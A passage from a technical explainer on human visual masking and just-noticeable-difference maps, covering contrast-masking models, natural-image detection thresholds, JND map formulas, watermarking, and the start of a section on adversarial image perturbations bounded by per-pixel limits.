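Very faint maskers instead lowered the threshold, by a factor of two and a half for a masker of 0.4% contrast at the target's own frequency. In a field 6 degrees wide, only maskers between about 0.05% and 0.8% did this, and the effect mostly vanished when the masker and target frequencies differed by half an octave. On a sky with a pixel value of 200, a change of one step up and down has a contrast of 1.1%, so an ordinary image file can hardly contain such a masker. In a strip 0.75 degrees wide, however, maskers of up to 2% or 3% lowered the threshold at every frequency Legge and Foley tried. A sky with a trace of film grain should therefore get the threshold for a flat region.

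Without a masker, widening the field of stripes from 0.75 to 6 degrees lowered the contrast threshold from about 0.50% to 0.29%, but it made very little difference once the masker's contrast was above 6.4%. The eye therefore seems to gain much less from pooling over a large area of strong texture than over a large flat sky, at least for stripes this coarse.

### Responses divided by their neighbours

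Legge and Foley explained their results with a model of a single detector. The detector first filters the image, so that it responds mostly to stripes near its preferred frequency. It then converts the filtered contrast $r$ into a response

$$F(r) = \frac{45\,|r|^{2.4}}{r^2 + 0.0075^2},$$

and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the result. The observer picks the exposure with the larger response.

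For small $r$, the response grows as $r^{2.4}$, so it gets steeper as $r$ increases. A faint masker moves the detector onto this steeper part, where the same small target produces a larger change in response and is easier to detect. For large $r$, the response is close to $45\,r^{0.4}$, which gets flatter. Its slope is $18\,r^{-0.6}$, so the extra contrast needed for a fixed change in response grows as $r^{0.6}$, close to the measured exponent. The predicted size of the threshold is also about right. In the forced-choice formula from earlier, being correct 79% of the time requires a change in response of 1.14. At a masker contrast of 20%, the slope is 47, so the threshold should be $1.14/47$, or 2.4%, compared with 2.8% from the fitted power law.

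In Legge and Foley's model, a masker can raise the threshold only by exciting the same filter that detects the target. According to Foley et al. (2007), however, masking is now known to depend on inhibition, and a much wider range of patterns can inhibit a filter than can excite it. John Foley had already included this in a 1994 model, where the pooled activity of other filters divides each filter's response. Vision scientists call this divisive normalisation, or contrast gain control.

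Watson and Solomon (1997), in *Model of visual contrast gain control and pattern masking*, turned the idea into a program that takes any pair of images. It works as follows:

1. Weight the image by the contrast sensitivity function.
2. Pass it through a bank of filters, each tuned to one place, frequency and orientation. Call the output of one filter $x$.
3. Raise $x$ to a power $p$, which suppresses small outputs and amplifies large ones.
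4. Add up the outputs of this filter and its neighbours, each raised to a power $q$ and weighted by its closeness $h_j$.
5. Divide:

$$R = \frac{x^p}{b^q + \sum_j h_j\,x_j^{\,q}}.$$

6. Do the same for the other image, subtract the two sets of responses, and combine the differences into one number. If it exceeds 1, the model predicts that people can tell the images apart.

The constant $b$ prevents division by zero and sets the contrast at which inhibition begins to matter. In Foley's model, $p$ is usually between 2 and 3 and $q$ is about 2.

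An example with made-up numbers shows why matching textures hide noise best. Let $p = q = 2$, $b = 1$ and every weight be 1, and suppose some noise adds 1 to the output of one filter. On a flat patch, the filter's response goes from 0 to $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. On a texture that excites only a neighbouring filter, with an output of 10, the response goes from 0 to $1/(1+1+100)$, a change of 0.0098. On a texture that excites the same filter, also with an output of 10, the response goes from $100/101$ to $121/122$, a change of only 0.0017. The change is smallest here because the matching texture has already pushed the response close to its maximum, while the unmatched texture inhibits the filter but leaves its response at zero until the noise is added. Real neighbouring filters have smaller weights, so an unmatched texture hides less noise than it does in this example.

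In Watson and Solomon's illustration of the model, inhibition spreads across almost all orientations but stays largely within one band of frequencies. Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) used masking to estimate the width of a single filter's band and got 2.5 octaves for coarse patterns and 1.25 for fine ones. They assumed, as Legge and Foley did, that the masker works by exciting the detecting filter, so their widths probably combine the filter's tuning with that of its inhibition. That combined range is still the useful one for hiding noise. To hide fine noise, a texture must be roughly as fine as the noise, so an out-of-focus gravel path can have plenty of coarse contrast and still leave fine noise visible.

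Random pixel noise contains every orientation, so a texture with a single direction, such as combed hair or long grass, hides only part of it well.

### Targets in photographs

Stripes are a poor substitute for natural textures such as gravel, and measurements on photographs give a different rule. For *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017) cut 1,204 greyscale photographs into millions of patches, each 0.8 degrees wide, and sorted them by three properties: average luminance $L$, RMS contrast $C$, and similarity $S$ to the target. Similarity compares how much of each frequency and orientation the patch and the target contain, regardless of where the light and dark parts fall. A perfect match would have a similarity of 1, and the patches they used ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 for the main target.

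The two targets were a small patch of stripes at 4 cycles per degree and a plaid made of two such sets of stripes. On each trial, one of three observers saw a patch not shown before and said whether it contained the target. Sebastian and colleagues set the threshold at 69% correct, which corresponds to $d' = 1$ in a task with a single image. They varied one property at a time, holding the other two at their medians, and the threshold rose approximately linearly with each.

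They explain the lines with a simple detector. It multiplies the light at every point of the patch by the corresponding point of the target pattern and adds up the products. On patches without a target, this sum varies from one patch to the next, because some bits of bark or gravel happen to look slightly like the target. A target of amplitude $a$ shifts the whole distribution of sums by $a$. If the distribution has a standard deviation $\sigma$, then $d' = a/\sigma$, and the amplitude at threshold is simply $\sigma$. It only remains to measure how much the sum varies across natural patches, and this requires no observers. Over the 2,000 combinations of target and patch type, one formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in $\sigma$:

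$$\sigma = 1.38\;L\,(C - 0.0154)\,(S - 0.0712).$$

Human thresholds were a constant factor of $1/\sqrt{0.124}$, or 2.8, higher than $\sigma$. With only this factor to adjust, the detector predicted the thresholds for both targets and for patches with and without their surroundings. The correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.98.

The straight line for contrast is expected if the background's own variation sets the limit, because doubling the contrast of every patch doubles every sum and therefore their spread. For the photographs, the line is slightly steeper than proportional because of the small constant 0.0154.

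Since $\sigma$ is proportional to $L$, dividing the threshold amplitude by $L$ turns it into a contrast that no longer depends on brightness, as Weber's law requires:

$$\frac{a_t}{L} \approx 3.9\,(C - 0.015)\,(S - 0.071).$$

At a similarity of 0.25, the threshold is about 3% for a faint texture with an RMS contrast of 6%, 7% for a texture with a contrast of 12%, and 19% for one with a contrast of 29%. The threshold is nearly five times as high for the most similar patches as for the least similar. An estimate based on contrast alone can therefore be wrong by a large factor, even when the contrast is measured exactly.

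The formula fails on flat regions, because the detector would be perfect on a background with no contrast. Sebastian and colleagues say that a fuller model would need a fixed amount of neural noise, which would bring back the flat-region threshold as contrast falls to zero. They also tested people along only three lines through the space of patches, and the evidence that the three effects multiply in people came from pilot data that they did not present. However, *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler, 2023), from the same group, summarises the earlier work as showing a threshold proportional to the product of all three.

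The observers also knew exactly where the target would appear. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* (2022) reports thresholds about ten times as high when the target could be anywhere in the background, and attributes part of the gap to this uncertainty about position. Other differences in method may explain the rest. Someone who examines a picture with noise all over it doesn't have to find the noise first, so the lower thresholds are the safer guide. A perturbation confined to one small spot would be harder to notice than those thresholds suggest.

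### Why the exponent is 0.62 in one experiment and 1 in another

As RMS contrast rises from 6% to 29%, the formula for photographs raises the threshold by a factor of 6.2, while a power law with an exponent of 0.62 raises it by a factor of 2.7. The formulas also give different thresholds at the same contrast. Stripes with an RMS contrast of 20% have a Michelson contrast of 28%, for which Legge and Foley's formula gives a threshold of 3.4%. For the same RMS contrast and a similarity of 0.25, the photograph formula gives about 13%, nearly four times as high. The targets differed in size and frequency, but this gap is too large to ignore when judging whether noise is visible.

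Neither number is fixed. Legge and Foley report that Legge's measurements at other frequencies, with masker and target matched, gave exponents of 0.28 at 0.25 cycles per degree, 0.62 at 1, 0.67 at 4 and 0.70 at 16. They also cite laboratories that found an exponent of 1.

The two experiments limit the observer in different ways. Legge and Foley's masker was the same regular stripes in both exposures, so nothing in the background could pass for a target. Noise inside the visual system limited the observers, and the response it disturbs flattens as contrast rises. In the photographs, the background was new every time and could itself look like a target, and its variation grows in proportion to its contrast.

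A detector that knew the background exactly could subtract it and never make a mistake, at any contrast, yet people have trouble even when the background is a fixed pattern of stripes. Sebastian and colleagues argue that the visual system divides by brightness, contrast and similarity automatically and at an early stage, because in nature the background is almost always new. With a fixed background in the laboratory, the division weakens the signal for no benefit. They tested this by varying the type of patch and the strength of the target at random from trial to trial. The simple detector should do worse here, because no single cut-off suits every background, but people did about as well as before. A detector that divides by the estimated spread reproduced this result. The experiment supports the division, but the evolutionary explanation for it remains an argument.

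Whether the background repeats can't be the whole explanation, however. Chandler, Gaubatz and Hemami (2009), in *A Patch-Based Structural Masking Model with an Application to Compression*, showed people the same patch of a photograph over and over, with and without distortion, side by side. They then fitted the division model separately to patches of texture, patches with a single edge or a few edges, and "structures", meaning recognisable content such as a hand or a flower. At high contrast, the model implies a simple rule for the exponent. If every filter's output scales with the masker's contrast $C$, the numerator grows as $C^p$ and the denominator as $C^q$, and the contrast needed for a fixed change in response grows as

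$$C_t \propto C^{\,1-(p-q)}.$$

Legge and Foley's values of 2.4 for $p$ and 2 for $q$ give an exponent of 0.6. Chandler and colleagues fixed $p$ at 2.4 and found $q$ to be 2.32 for textures, 1.94 for structures and 1.72 for edges, which gives exponents of 0.92, 0.54 and 0.32. So the relationship is nearly linear for irregular texture, even when the observer has seen the texture dozens of times and has the clean copy alongside.

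Perhaps people can't remember gravel well enough to subtract it, so it stays random to them, while stripes and edges are simple enough to learn. Chandler and colleagues mention a related idea, entropy masking, which attributes part of masking to the observer's unfamiliarity with the masker, but they say nobody had yet built a computational model of it. By contrast, Watson and Solomon's program subtracts the responses to one image from the responses to the other, which they concede assumes the observer has photographic memory.

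The straight line better describes how the threshold grows for gravel, bark or foliage. For fabric stripes, railings and outlines, the threshold grows much more slowly, so the straight line would overestimate how much noise they hide. If the type of background is unclear, a claim that noise is invisible should rest on the lower of the two thresholds.

### Where variance promises too much

RMS contrast is the easiest measure of texture to compute, but it depends on variance, so it is misleading wherever the variance comes from something other than irregular detail spread evenly over the patch.

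A patch can have high RMS contrast but no texture. If its left half is sky with a pixel value of 200 and its right half is a plain wall with a value of 100, the luminances are about 46 and 10 cd/m², so the RMS contrast is 64%, higher than that of most gravel. Noise would still be easy to see on either side of the boundary.

Chandler and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 14 small patches from photographs, four of texture, five of structure and five of edges, and rescaled each to RMS contrasts of up to 64%. The distortion was the kind that image compression produces, with a frequency of about 4.6 cycles per degree. Four people, one of them an author, had to pick the distorted copy. These are the average thresholds, as RMS contrasts:

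| Type of patch | Threshold, patch contrast 1% | Threshold, patch contrast 64% |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.80% | 12.3% |
| Structure | 0.82% | 7.5% |
| Edge | 0.89% | 2.9% |

At 1% contrast, where the patches were barely visible, their content made no difference. At 64%, texture hid about four times as much distortion as an edge with the same variance. Chandler and colleagues had sorted the patches by eye and call the three categories somewhat artificial, but thresholds generally rose as they expected, from simple edges to complex texture.

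These numbers allow a rough check of random grey noise at ±8 on a mid-grey background. Its RMS contrast is 13.5% in total and 1.8% in the band that Chandler and colleagues tested, based on the share of power worked out earlier for the sky. That 1.8% is about twice the threshold on a nearly flat patch, about one-seventh of the threshold on strong texture, and about 60% of the threshold on a strong edge. The margin on the edge is too small to rely on. The noise also has twice as much contrast in the next band up, where they took no measurements.

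Programs that predict masking make this mistake. Chandler and colleagues added compression noise to a photograph of a horse against the sky and had a standard division model mark the ten patches with the most visible distortion. People see the noise most clearly in the flat sky around the horse's ears. The model missed those patches because the outline of the ears gave them a lot of contrast, which the model treated as masking the noise. Refitting the model's constants to edges more than halved its average error on them, but its correlation with the measured thresholds stayed below 0.6.

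Regular patterns also hide less noise than irregular ones with the same variance. A brick wall or a woven shirt can have as much variance as gravel, but its repetition lets the viewer predict what each part should look like, so a departure stands out. Two results support this. Thresholds for Legge and Foley's stripes, the extreme case of regularity, were lower than those for photographs, and the structures in the table above hid less than texture did at equal contrast. No experiment described here varied regularity alone, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

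*Local masking in natural images* (Alam, Vilankar and colleagues, 2014) tested such shortcuts on whole photographs by building a database of threshold maps, which give a measured threshold for every patch of a picture. The dissertation *Visual masking in natural scenes*, which covers this line of work, describes maps for 30 photographs. Observers looked for a faint vertical target at 3.7 cycles per degree in patches 1.9 degrees wide, choosing among three options on each trial. Of the simple measures computed from each patch, sharpness had the highest correlation with the thresholds, at 0.7. The others were all below 0.52, so each explains at most about a quarter of the variation. A division model fitted to the data reached 0.83, with a typical error of 5.2 decibels, a factor of 1.8. Adding a correction for recognisable structures, which make distortion easier to see, raised the correlation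 for a picture of geckos from 0.68 to 0.77.

Variance predicts masking better for colour distortion than for brightness distortion. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports relatively high correlations between thresholds and variance, edge density and entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are) when only the colour channels are distorted. The colour part of adversarial noise falls into these channels, but predicting how well texture hides the brightness part still requires a better measure than variance.

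The last failure occurs at a flat gap inside a busy area, such as one smooth stone in gravel. In *Local reliability weighting explains identification of partially masked objects in natural images*, Sebastian, Seemiller and Geisler (2020) studied targets that lie partly on strong texture and partly on weak. People's results fit a detector that weights each location by its reliability, so that evidence from the weakly textured parts counts most. In *Pattern detection in natural images*, a dissertation that reports a similar experiment, varying the contrast beneath the target substantially affected how easily people detected it.

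A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of a patch has an RMS contrast of 5% and the other half 25%, with the same average brightness. The contrast of the whole patch is 18%. Now add noise that would be exactly at threshold, $d' = 1$, on an even texture of 18%. If thresholds are proportional to local contrast and the observer weights each half by its reliability, the squares of the two $d'$ values add up:

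$$d'^2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{18}{5}\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{18}{25}\right)^2 \approx 6.5 + 0.3.$$

This gives $d' \approx 2.6$, or 97% correct in a two-way forced choice, compared with 76% for the even texture. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the quiet half. A program that measures variance over the whole patch would classify this noise as borderline, even though an observer would find it easily.

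Measuring contrast in smaller windows catches more of these gaps, and the size of a gap determines which noise shows in it. A smooth stone 19 pixels across covers about a tenth of a square degree at the viewing distance used earlier. In castleCSF, shrinking a patch from one square degree to this size nearly triples the threshold for stripes eight pixels wide, as the flat-region figures showed, but raises the threshold for one-pixel stripes only from 14% to 18%. Small gaps therefore help hide blotchy noise but do almost nothing to hide the finest noise.

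## Building a visibility map for a whole image

Working out visibility thresholds patch by patch takes a long time for a photograph that contains sky, gravel, a railing and a face. A JND map automates the work by estimating a threshold for every pixel. Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder based on the measure of just-noticeable-distortion*, built an influential early version to determine how much detail an image compressor could discard before anyone noticed. Engineers still use their method, partly because it requires only the image itself.

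### The calculation, step by step

The recipe uses grey pixel values from 0 to 255.

1. Average the values around each pixel to get its background $B$, then calculate a luminance term:

$$A = \begin{cases} 17\left(1-\sqrt{B/127}\right)+3 & \text{if } B \le 127 \\[4pt] \dfrac{3}{128}(B-127)+3 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This gives 20 steps at black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 at white.

2. Measure the local gradient $G$. Four small filters, one each for the horizontal, the vertical and the two diagonals, compare the pixels on either side of a line. Each filter weights its pixels 1, 3, 8, 3, 1 and divides by 16, so the result is an average difference in pixel values. $G$ is the largest of the four, ignoring sign, and the texture term is $M = 0.115\,G$.

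3. Combine the two terms into a threshold:

$$T = A + M - c\,\min(A, M).$$

4. Divide the size of the perturbation at each pixel by $T$. Where the ratio is above 1, the noise should be visible.

Brightness and texture both raise the threshold, but their effects overlap, so the last term in step 3 reduces the sum to avoid counting the overlap twice. Setting $c = 0$ gives the plain sum, which is too high, and setting $c = 1$ gives the larger of the two terms, which is Chou and Li's original rule. The version with $c$ between 0 and 1 first appeared in *Perceptually adaptive hybrid video encoding based on just-noticeable-distortion profile* (2003), though most later work cites a 2005 paper by Yang and colleagues for it.

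The published constants don't quite agree. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity*, set $c$ to 0.3 and say that Yang did the same, while Wu, Shi and Lin (2019), in *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, give Yang's value as 0.25. More seriously, both papers omit the "+3" for dark backgrounds from the luminance formula, as do Fernandez and colleagues in the map they used for image indexing. Without it, the threshold drops almost to zero just below mid-grey and then jumps to 3. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, include the "+3" in both halves of the formula, which makes the curve continuous.

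The scale of the gradient filter also matters. Fernandez and colleagues use a Sobel filter, which weights its pixels 1, 2, 1. Unless the program divides the result by 4, every gradient is four times as large and the constants no longer fit.

### Sky and gravel under a budget of 8

Take a flat patch of sky with a pixel value of 200 and a perturbation that changes every pixel by 8. The gradient is zero, so only the luminance term is left:

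$$T = \frac{3}{128}(200-127) + 3 = 4.7.$$

The perturbation is 1.7 times the threshold, so it should be visible.

Now take gravel with an average value of 110 and a gradient of 60. The luminance term is $17(1-\sqrt{110/127})+3 = 4.2$ and the texture term is $0.115 \times 60 = 6.9$. With $c = 0.3$,

$$T = 4.2 + 6.9 - 0.3 \times 4.2 = 9.8.$$

The perturbation is about 0.8 times the threshold, so it should be hidden.

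The result for the sky is the same in every version of the recipe, but the result for the gravel is fragile:

| Version | Gravel threshold (steps) | Change of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang's rule, $c = 0.3$ | 9.8 | hidden |
| Yang's rule, $c = 0.25$ | 10.0 | hidden |
| Yang's rule, "+3" left out | 7.7 | visible |
| Chou and Li's rule (larger term) | 6.9 | visible |
| Yang's rule, gradient of 45 | 8.1 | borderline |
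| Wu's 2017 rule, irregular gravel | 19.6 | hidden |

Wu and Li's 2017 model adds a measure of irregularity. It finds the direction of the gradient at each pixel, sorts the directions into bins 12 degrees wide, and counts how many different bins occur in a window of three by three pixels. If the count is $N$, the pattern term is

$$P = \log_2(1+G)\cdot\frac{0.8\,N^{2.7}}{N^2+0.1^2}.$$

The model takes the larger of this and a curved version of the texture term, then applies Yang's rule. The table entry assumes six different directions and restores the "+3". A railing with the same gradient but only two directions gets a threshold of 10.9. The model therefore separates gravel from railings by raising the threshold for gravel. The railing's threshold is still slightly above the 9.8 that Yang's rule gives without any allowance for regularity.

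The earlier estimates for flat regions suggest that 4.7 is too high for the sky. The castleCSF threshold for random grey noise on the same background was about 2.7 steps in a small patch and 1.6 in a large one. On any flat area brighter than about 170, the luminance formula would also count as invisible the noise that Fernandez and colleagues saw at a cap of 4.

For strong texture, the map probably errs the other way and overstates visibility. In the rough check against Chandler and colleagues' thresholds, random noise of ±8 reached only about a seventh of the threshold on strong texture in the band they tested, but the map gives 0.8 of the threshold. The 2019 survey also concludes that the basic recipe sets thresholds too low in texture and too high at edges.

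### Thresholds for each frequency

A pixel map gives the sky one threshold, 4.7 steps, whatever pattern the noise forms. On the desktop set-up used earlier, castleCSF predicts a threshold of 0.74 steps for eight-pixel stripes and 12.6 for one-pixel stripes. A pixel map can't represent this difference because it treats each pixel separately.

Frequency-domain models cut the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), as JPEG does. The DCT rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to very fine. Each pattern has a coefficient that measures its strength, and the model sets a threshold for each coefficient.

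Wu and colleagues' survey sets out one such formula, from a 2009 model by Wei and Ngan. For a pattern with a frequency of $w$ cycles per degree, it starts from

$$t(w) = \frac{e^{0.18w}}{1.33+0.11w},$$

then corrects for the pattern's direction and the block's brightness. At 60 pixels per degree, the horizontal patterns in a block have frequencies of 3.75, 7.5 and so on up to 26.25 cycles per degree.

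The sky shows what this adds. When each pixel goes up or down by 8 at random, the transform spreads the noise evenly, and every coefficient changes by about 8 on average (root mean square). On a flat background of 200, the formula gives:

| Frequency (cycles per degree) | Threshold for the coefficient | Noise relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 7.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
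| 26.25 | 40 | 0.2 |

As in the earlier calculation by frequency bands, the coarse part of the noise shows and the finest part doesn't.

The best-known model of this kind is Andrew Watson's from 1993, which he designed to choose JPEG settings for each image. Its starting thresholds come from a model of the type described in *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression*. The model in that paper predicts whether people can see an error in one coefficient, counting only luminance error, and extends the measurements to other screens and viewing distances.

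Watson then adjusts the threshold $t$ for each block. He multiplies it by the block's brightness relative to the image average, raised to the power 0.649, so that a block half as bright as average has thresholds about 36% lower. He then allows for texture. If the image's own coefficient is $k$, the new threshold is

$$m = \max\left(t,\; |k|^{0.7}\,t^{0.3}\right).$$

A coefficient ten times its threshold raises that threshold by a factor of $10^{0.7}$, or about 5. The last step divides each error by its threshold, raises the ratios to the fourth power so that the largest ones dominate, and combines them.

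In Watson's model, a coefficient can only mask errors in the same pattern and the same block, although real masking extends beyond both. The 2019 survey similarly criticizes the whole family of models for estimating masking poorly in complicated texture, because they treat each block separately from its surroundings.

### Predictors that compare two images

A visible-difference predictor simulates more of the visual system. Its input is the original image and the altered one, in physical units of light, along with the number of pixels per degree. HDR-VDP-2 is the version that HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results* describe. It works as follows:

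1. Blur both images to imitate the scattering of light inside the eye.
2. Convert the light into responses of the eye's cones and rods.
3. Split the responses into bands of frequency and orientation.
4. Weight the difference in each band by contrast sensitivity, and reduce it according to the contrast in the same band and in neighbouring bands.
5. Add up the evidence, allowing for the size of the visible area, to get a map of the probability that an observer detects a difference.

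The program also predicts an overall image quality score. ColorVideoVDP (2024), a later program in the same line, adds colour and motion and takes its sensitivity values from castleCSF.

The three approaches compare like this:

| | Pixel maps (Chou-Li, Yang, Wu) | DCT thresholds (Watson) | Difference predictors (HDR-VDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One image | One image, screen and distance | Two images in units of light, and distance |
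| Output | Largest unseen change at each pixel | Largest unseen change in each wave pattern | Probability of detection at each point |
| Pattern of the noise | Ignored | Included | Included |
| Masking between frequencies | Only through the gradient | None | Included |
| Main assumption | Pixel values stand in for light and contrast | Each block is independent | The screen's light output is known |

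A pixel map is convenient for designing a perturbation because the designer can calculate it once and use it as a limit. A difference predictor is better for the final check because by then the altered image exists and its noise has a definite pattern.

### How far the predictions miss

Most tests of pixel maps compare one map with another without measuring a threshold. The experimenter adds random noise in proportion to each map, scales the noise so that all the images contain the same total amount, and asks people which image looks better.

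In the test reported in the 2019 survey, 26 people compared one photograph with five noisy versions, each made using a different visibility map, and rated how much better the original looked, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 3 (far better). The average scores were 1.13 for Chou and Li's map, 1.38 for Yang's, 1.01 and 0.76 for two DCT models, and 0.34 for Wu's 2013 map, which allows for irregularity. Yang's map did worse than Chou and Li's, which it was meant to improve, but one photograph isn't enough to show which is better in general.

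In Wu and Li's 2017 test, 49 people compared the new map with four older models on 12 images, two at a time, using a similar scale. The new map beat the two DCT models by averages of 1.33 and 1.17, and the two pixel maps by 0.75 and 0.37. On two images it was slightly worse than one of the pixel maps. The answers varied a lot from person to person, which Wu and colleagues attributed partly to the faint noise and partly to their observers' lack of training.

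Because the experimenter rescales the noise, these tests check only how a map distributes noise over the image. A map with every threshold three times too high would get the same score. The noise was also strong, with a root-mean-square difference from the original of about 10 steps in the survey's images and about 12 in those of the 2017 test. The results are good evidence that a map should account for irregularity, but they provide no evidence that a change just under the map's threshold is invisible.

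Measured thresholds give a harder test. Liu and Allebach, in *Near-Threshold Perceptual Distortion Prediction Based on Optimal Structure Classification*, used the 1,080 patches of natural images in Alam and colleagues' masking database. Their own model first sorts small blocks of the patch into ten kinds of structure, such as smooth areas, edges and textures. It then applies a separately fitted masking formula to each kind and averages the tenth of the blocks with the strongest response, on the assumption that people judge an image by its worst areas. Testing on patches held back from the fitting gave these errors:

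| Model | Typical error (decibels) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity index (SSIM) | 7.16 | 2.3 |
| Watson and Solomon's division model | 6.65 | 2.2 |
| Liu and Allebach's model | 4.42 | 1.7 |

The division model did this badly even after Liu and Allebach tuned its constants on the same database. SSIM, which many papers on adversarial images report as evidence that the noise is invisible, did worst.

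The error of Liu and Allebach's model also varied with the kind of patch. It was 2.83 decibels on flat patches, 3.54 on strong texture and 4.01 on medium texture, but 10.83 on dark patches, which is equivalent to a factor of 3.5. They found that dark patches with little structure could look very similar but have completely different measured thresholds. Thresholds are therefore least predictable in the dark regions of a map, where luminance thresholds are highest. At a pixel value of 10, Chou and Li's curve gives a threshold of 15 steps, while the earlier calculation for coarse stripes in an office gave 2.9.

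HDR-VDP has a much smaller error on Foley's masking measurements, 2 decibels or a factor of 1.26, but those thresholds come from a single observer detecting a small patch of stripes over other stripes of the same frequency. The page also presents the comparison as a fitting result, so tuning may account for some of the agreement. Visibility in photographs is much harder to predict, as the division model's error shows.

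If the threshold could be off by a factor of 1.7, we can't conclude from the map that the gravel hides noise at 0.8 times the threshold. Dividing the threshold of 9.8 steps by 1.7 gives a more cautious limit of about 5.8 steps, which a change of 8 steps exceeds. The factor of 1.7 comes from a more careful model than the pixel recipe, and the recipe's error against measured thresholds is probably larger.

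### Maps learned from data

Newer maps replace the hand-made formulas with trained neural networks. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 model that uses the meaning of the image and a 2025 model that uses frequency information. Chou and Li's method uses neither, so learned maps could in principle correct some of its errors.

Training a network to predict visibility is difficult because few thresholds have been measured. Collecting the 1,080 in the masking database took many trials for every patch. Liu and Allebach cite a 2015 study in which a network trained on this database had an error of 5.55 decibels, slightly worse than the 5.24 decibels of a tuned division model in the same study. Networks have improved greatly since then, but showing that a new map is more accurate still requires testing it on measured thresholds.

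Zhao and colleagues use JND in a different sense. Their network predicts how much a vision model's internal signals can change before its performance on a task drops. Training rewards larger changes and penalizes altering the model's output. They tested the network on classifying images, detecting objects and outlining them. For the same amount of distortion, its changes preserved the model's performance better than random noise did.

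This threshold applies to a machine and doesn't limit what people see. A paper that reports a perturbation "below the JND" should therefore specify whose JND was used.

### Maps in image watermarking

Watermarking hides information in an image so that a program can recover it later. News agencies use it to mark the source of a photograph, and interest has grown in using it to label AI-generated pictures. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) gives imperceptibility as a watermark's first goal. A watermark also has to survive cropping and compression, which is easier when the hidden signal is strong. A JND map lets the designer put a strong signal in the gravel and a weak one in the sky.

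Fernandez and colleagues' indexing method shows how to build the map into the optimisation. The method alters the image by gradient descent, as many attacks and some watermarks do, and writes the altered image as

$$I = I_0 + \alpha\, H \odot \tanh(\delta).$$

Here $I_0$ is the original image, $H$ is the JND map, $\delta$ is the pattern the program optimises, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the program can try any $\delta$ without changing a pixel by more than $\alpha H$.

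Fernandez and colleagues also scale the map for each colour, multiplying it by about 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue, in inverse proportion to each colour's weight in brightness. They then set $\alpha$ to 3. For the sky at 200, the limits come to 3.4 steps for red, 1.7 for green and 8.9 for blue. If all three colours move together by their full limits, the grey value changes by about 3 steps, roughly two-thirds of the map's 4.7. This is above the castleCSF estimates for random grey noise, so a signal that reached these limits everywhere might show on a large sky. In practice their images changed much less, by an average of about 1.8 steps (root mean square).

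Designers commonly tune $\alpha$ by looking at the results, in which case the map controls only where the changes go. Some attacks depart further from the thresholds. For example, *AdvJND* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) squares the map and discards its absolute values, so the result can't show that the noise is below threshold.

A watermark can also tolerate a less accurate map, because viewers rarely have the original to compare with the marked image and usually aren't looking for a signal. A claim that an adversarial perturbation is invisible normally has to hold for people who see both versions and know that one has been altered.

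### Where a map goes wrong

Many of the errors arise because the maps were designed for compression. Chou and Li worked on image compression, the 2003 paper that introduced the combination rule was about video compression, and the book chapter *Computational Models for Just-Noticeable Differences* concentrates on models designed for compression. Compression errors depend on the image content, appearing as faint blocks in smooth areas, ripples beside edges and missing detail in texture. Adversarial noise can take any form that affects the classifier, so a model that predicts the visibility of compression errors well may fail on noise with a different pattern.

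Pixel maps also assume a screen and a viewing distance without including either in the formula. The tests in both of Wu's papers follow a television standard, which the 2019 survey illustrates with a viewing distance of four times the image height. At that distance, the number of pixels per degree is about 0.07 times the number of image rows, which is 36 for a 512-row image and only 16 for a 224-row image. One-pixel stripes in the smaller image have a frequency of about 8 cycles per degree, near the most visible range. On the desktop set-up used earlier, the same stripes have 30 cycles per degree and are almost invisible, but the pixel map is identical. DCT models and difference predictors do take the distance into account, but someone who publishes an image online doesn't know how far away its viewers will sit.

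None of the maps in the table above account for attention or memory either. According to the 2019 survey, people are more sensitive to changes in the places they attend to, and prior knowledge affects how they see very familiar things such as faces. The skin around an eye may have enough gradient to get a high threshold, even though viewers look there first.

Regular patterns get thresholds that are too high because their gradients are strong. Wu and Li show this on a photograph with a fence in front of grass. An older pixel map that separates texture from everything else treated the fence as texture and filled it with visible noise. Wu's 2013 map, which estimates irregularity, still put too much noise there. The 2017 map put less noise on the fence and more in the grass, but this is only one photograph, which they chose to illustrate their method.

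Isolated edges cause a similar error. Under the basic recipe, the outline of a building against the sky can have a gradient of 60 and get the same threshold of 9.8 as the gravel, although Chandler and colleagues' measurements showed that edges hide much less noise. In Wu and Li's picture of a horse, a map based only on the gradient put most of the noise along the horse's outline, where it was obvious, and little in the grass.

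Yang's model partly corrects this by running the Canny edge detector, a standard program for finding outlines, and reducing the texture term wherever the detector finds one. If the term were cut to a tenth, for instance, the threshold at the building's outline would fall from 9.8 to 4.7, and a change of 8 would count as visible. But gravel also consists of small outlines, so an edge detector sensitive enough to protect every building can lower the thresholds in gravel too. According to the survey, nobody has a rigorous definition of texture that would distinguish gravel from a building's outline.

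## Attacks that give each pixel its own limit

Since 2018, several groups have built attacks that put less noise in flat regions such as sky and more in textured ones such as gravel. They replace the single budget ε with a limit for each pixel, which either grows with the texture around it or comes from a just-noticeable-difference (JND) estimate. The largest pixel change increases, sometimes to most of the 0 to 255 range, but the attacks are designed to keep the noise from becoming more visible.

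### Why the attacker can afford it

Let $m_i$ be the value of the map at pixel $i$. The uniform rule $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ then becomes

$$|\delta_i| \le \alpha\, m_i,$$

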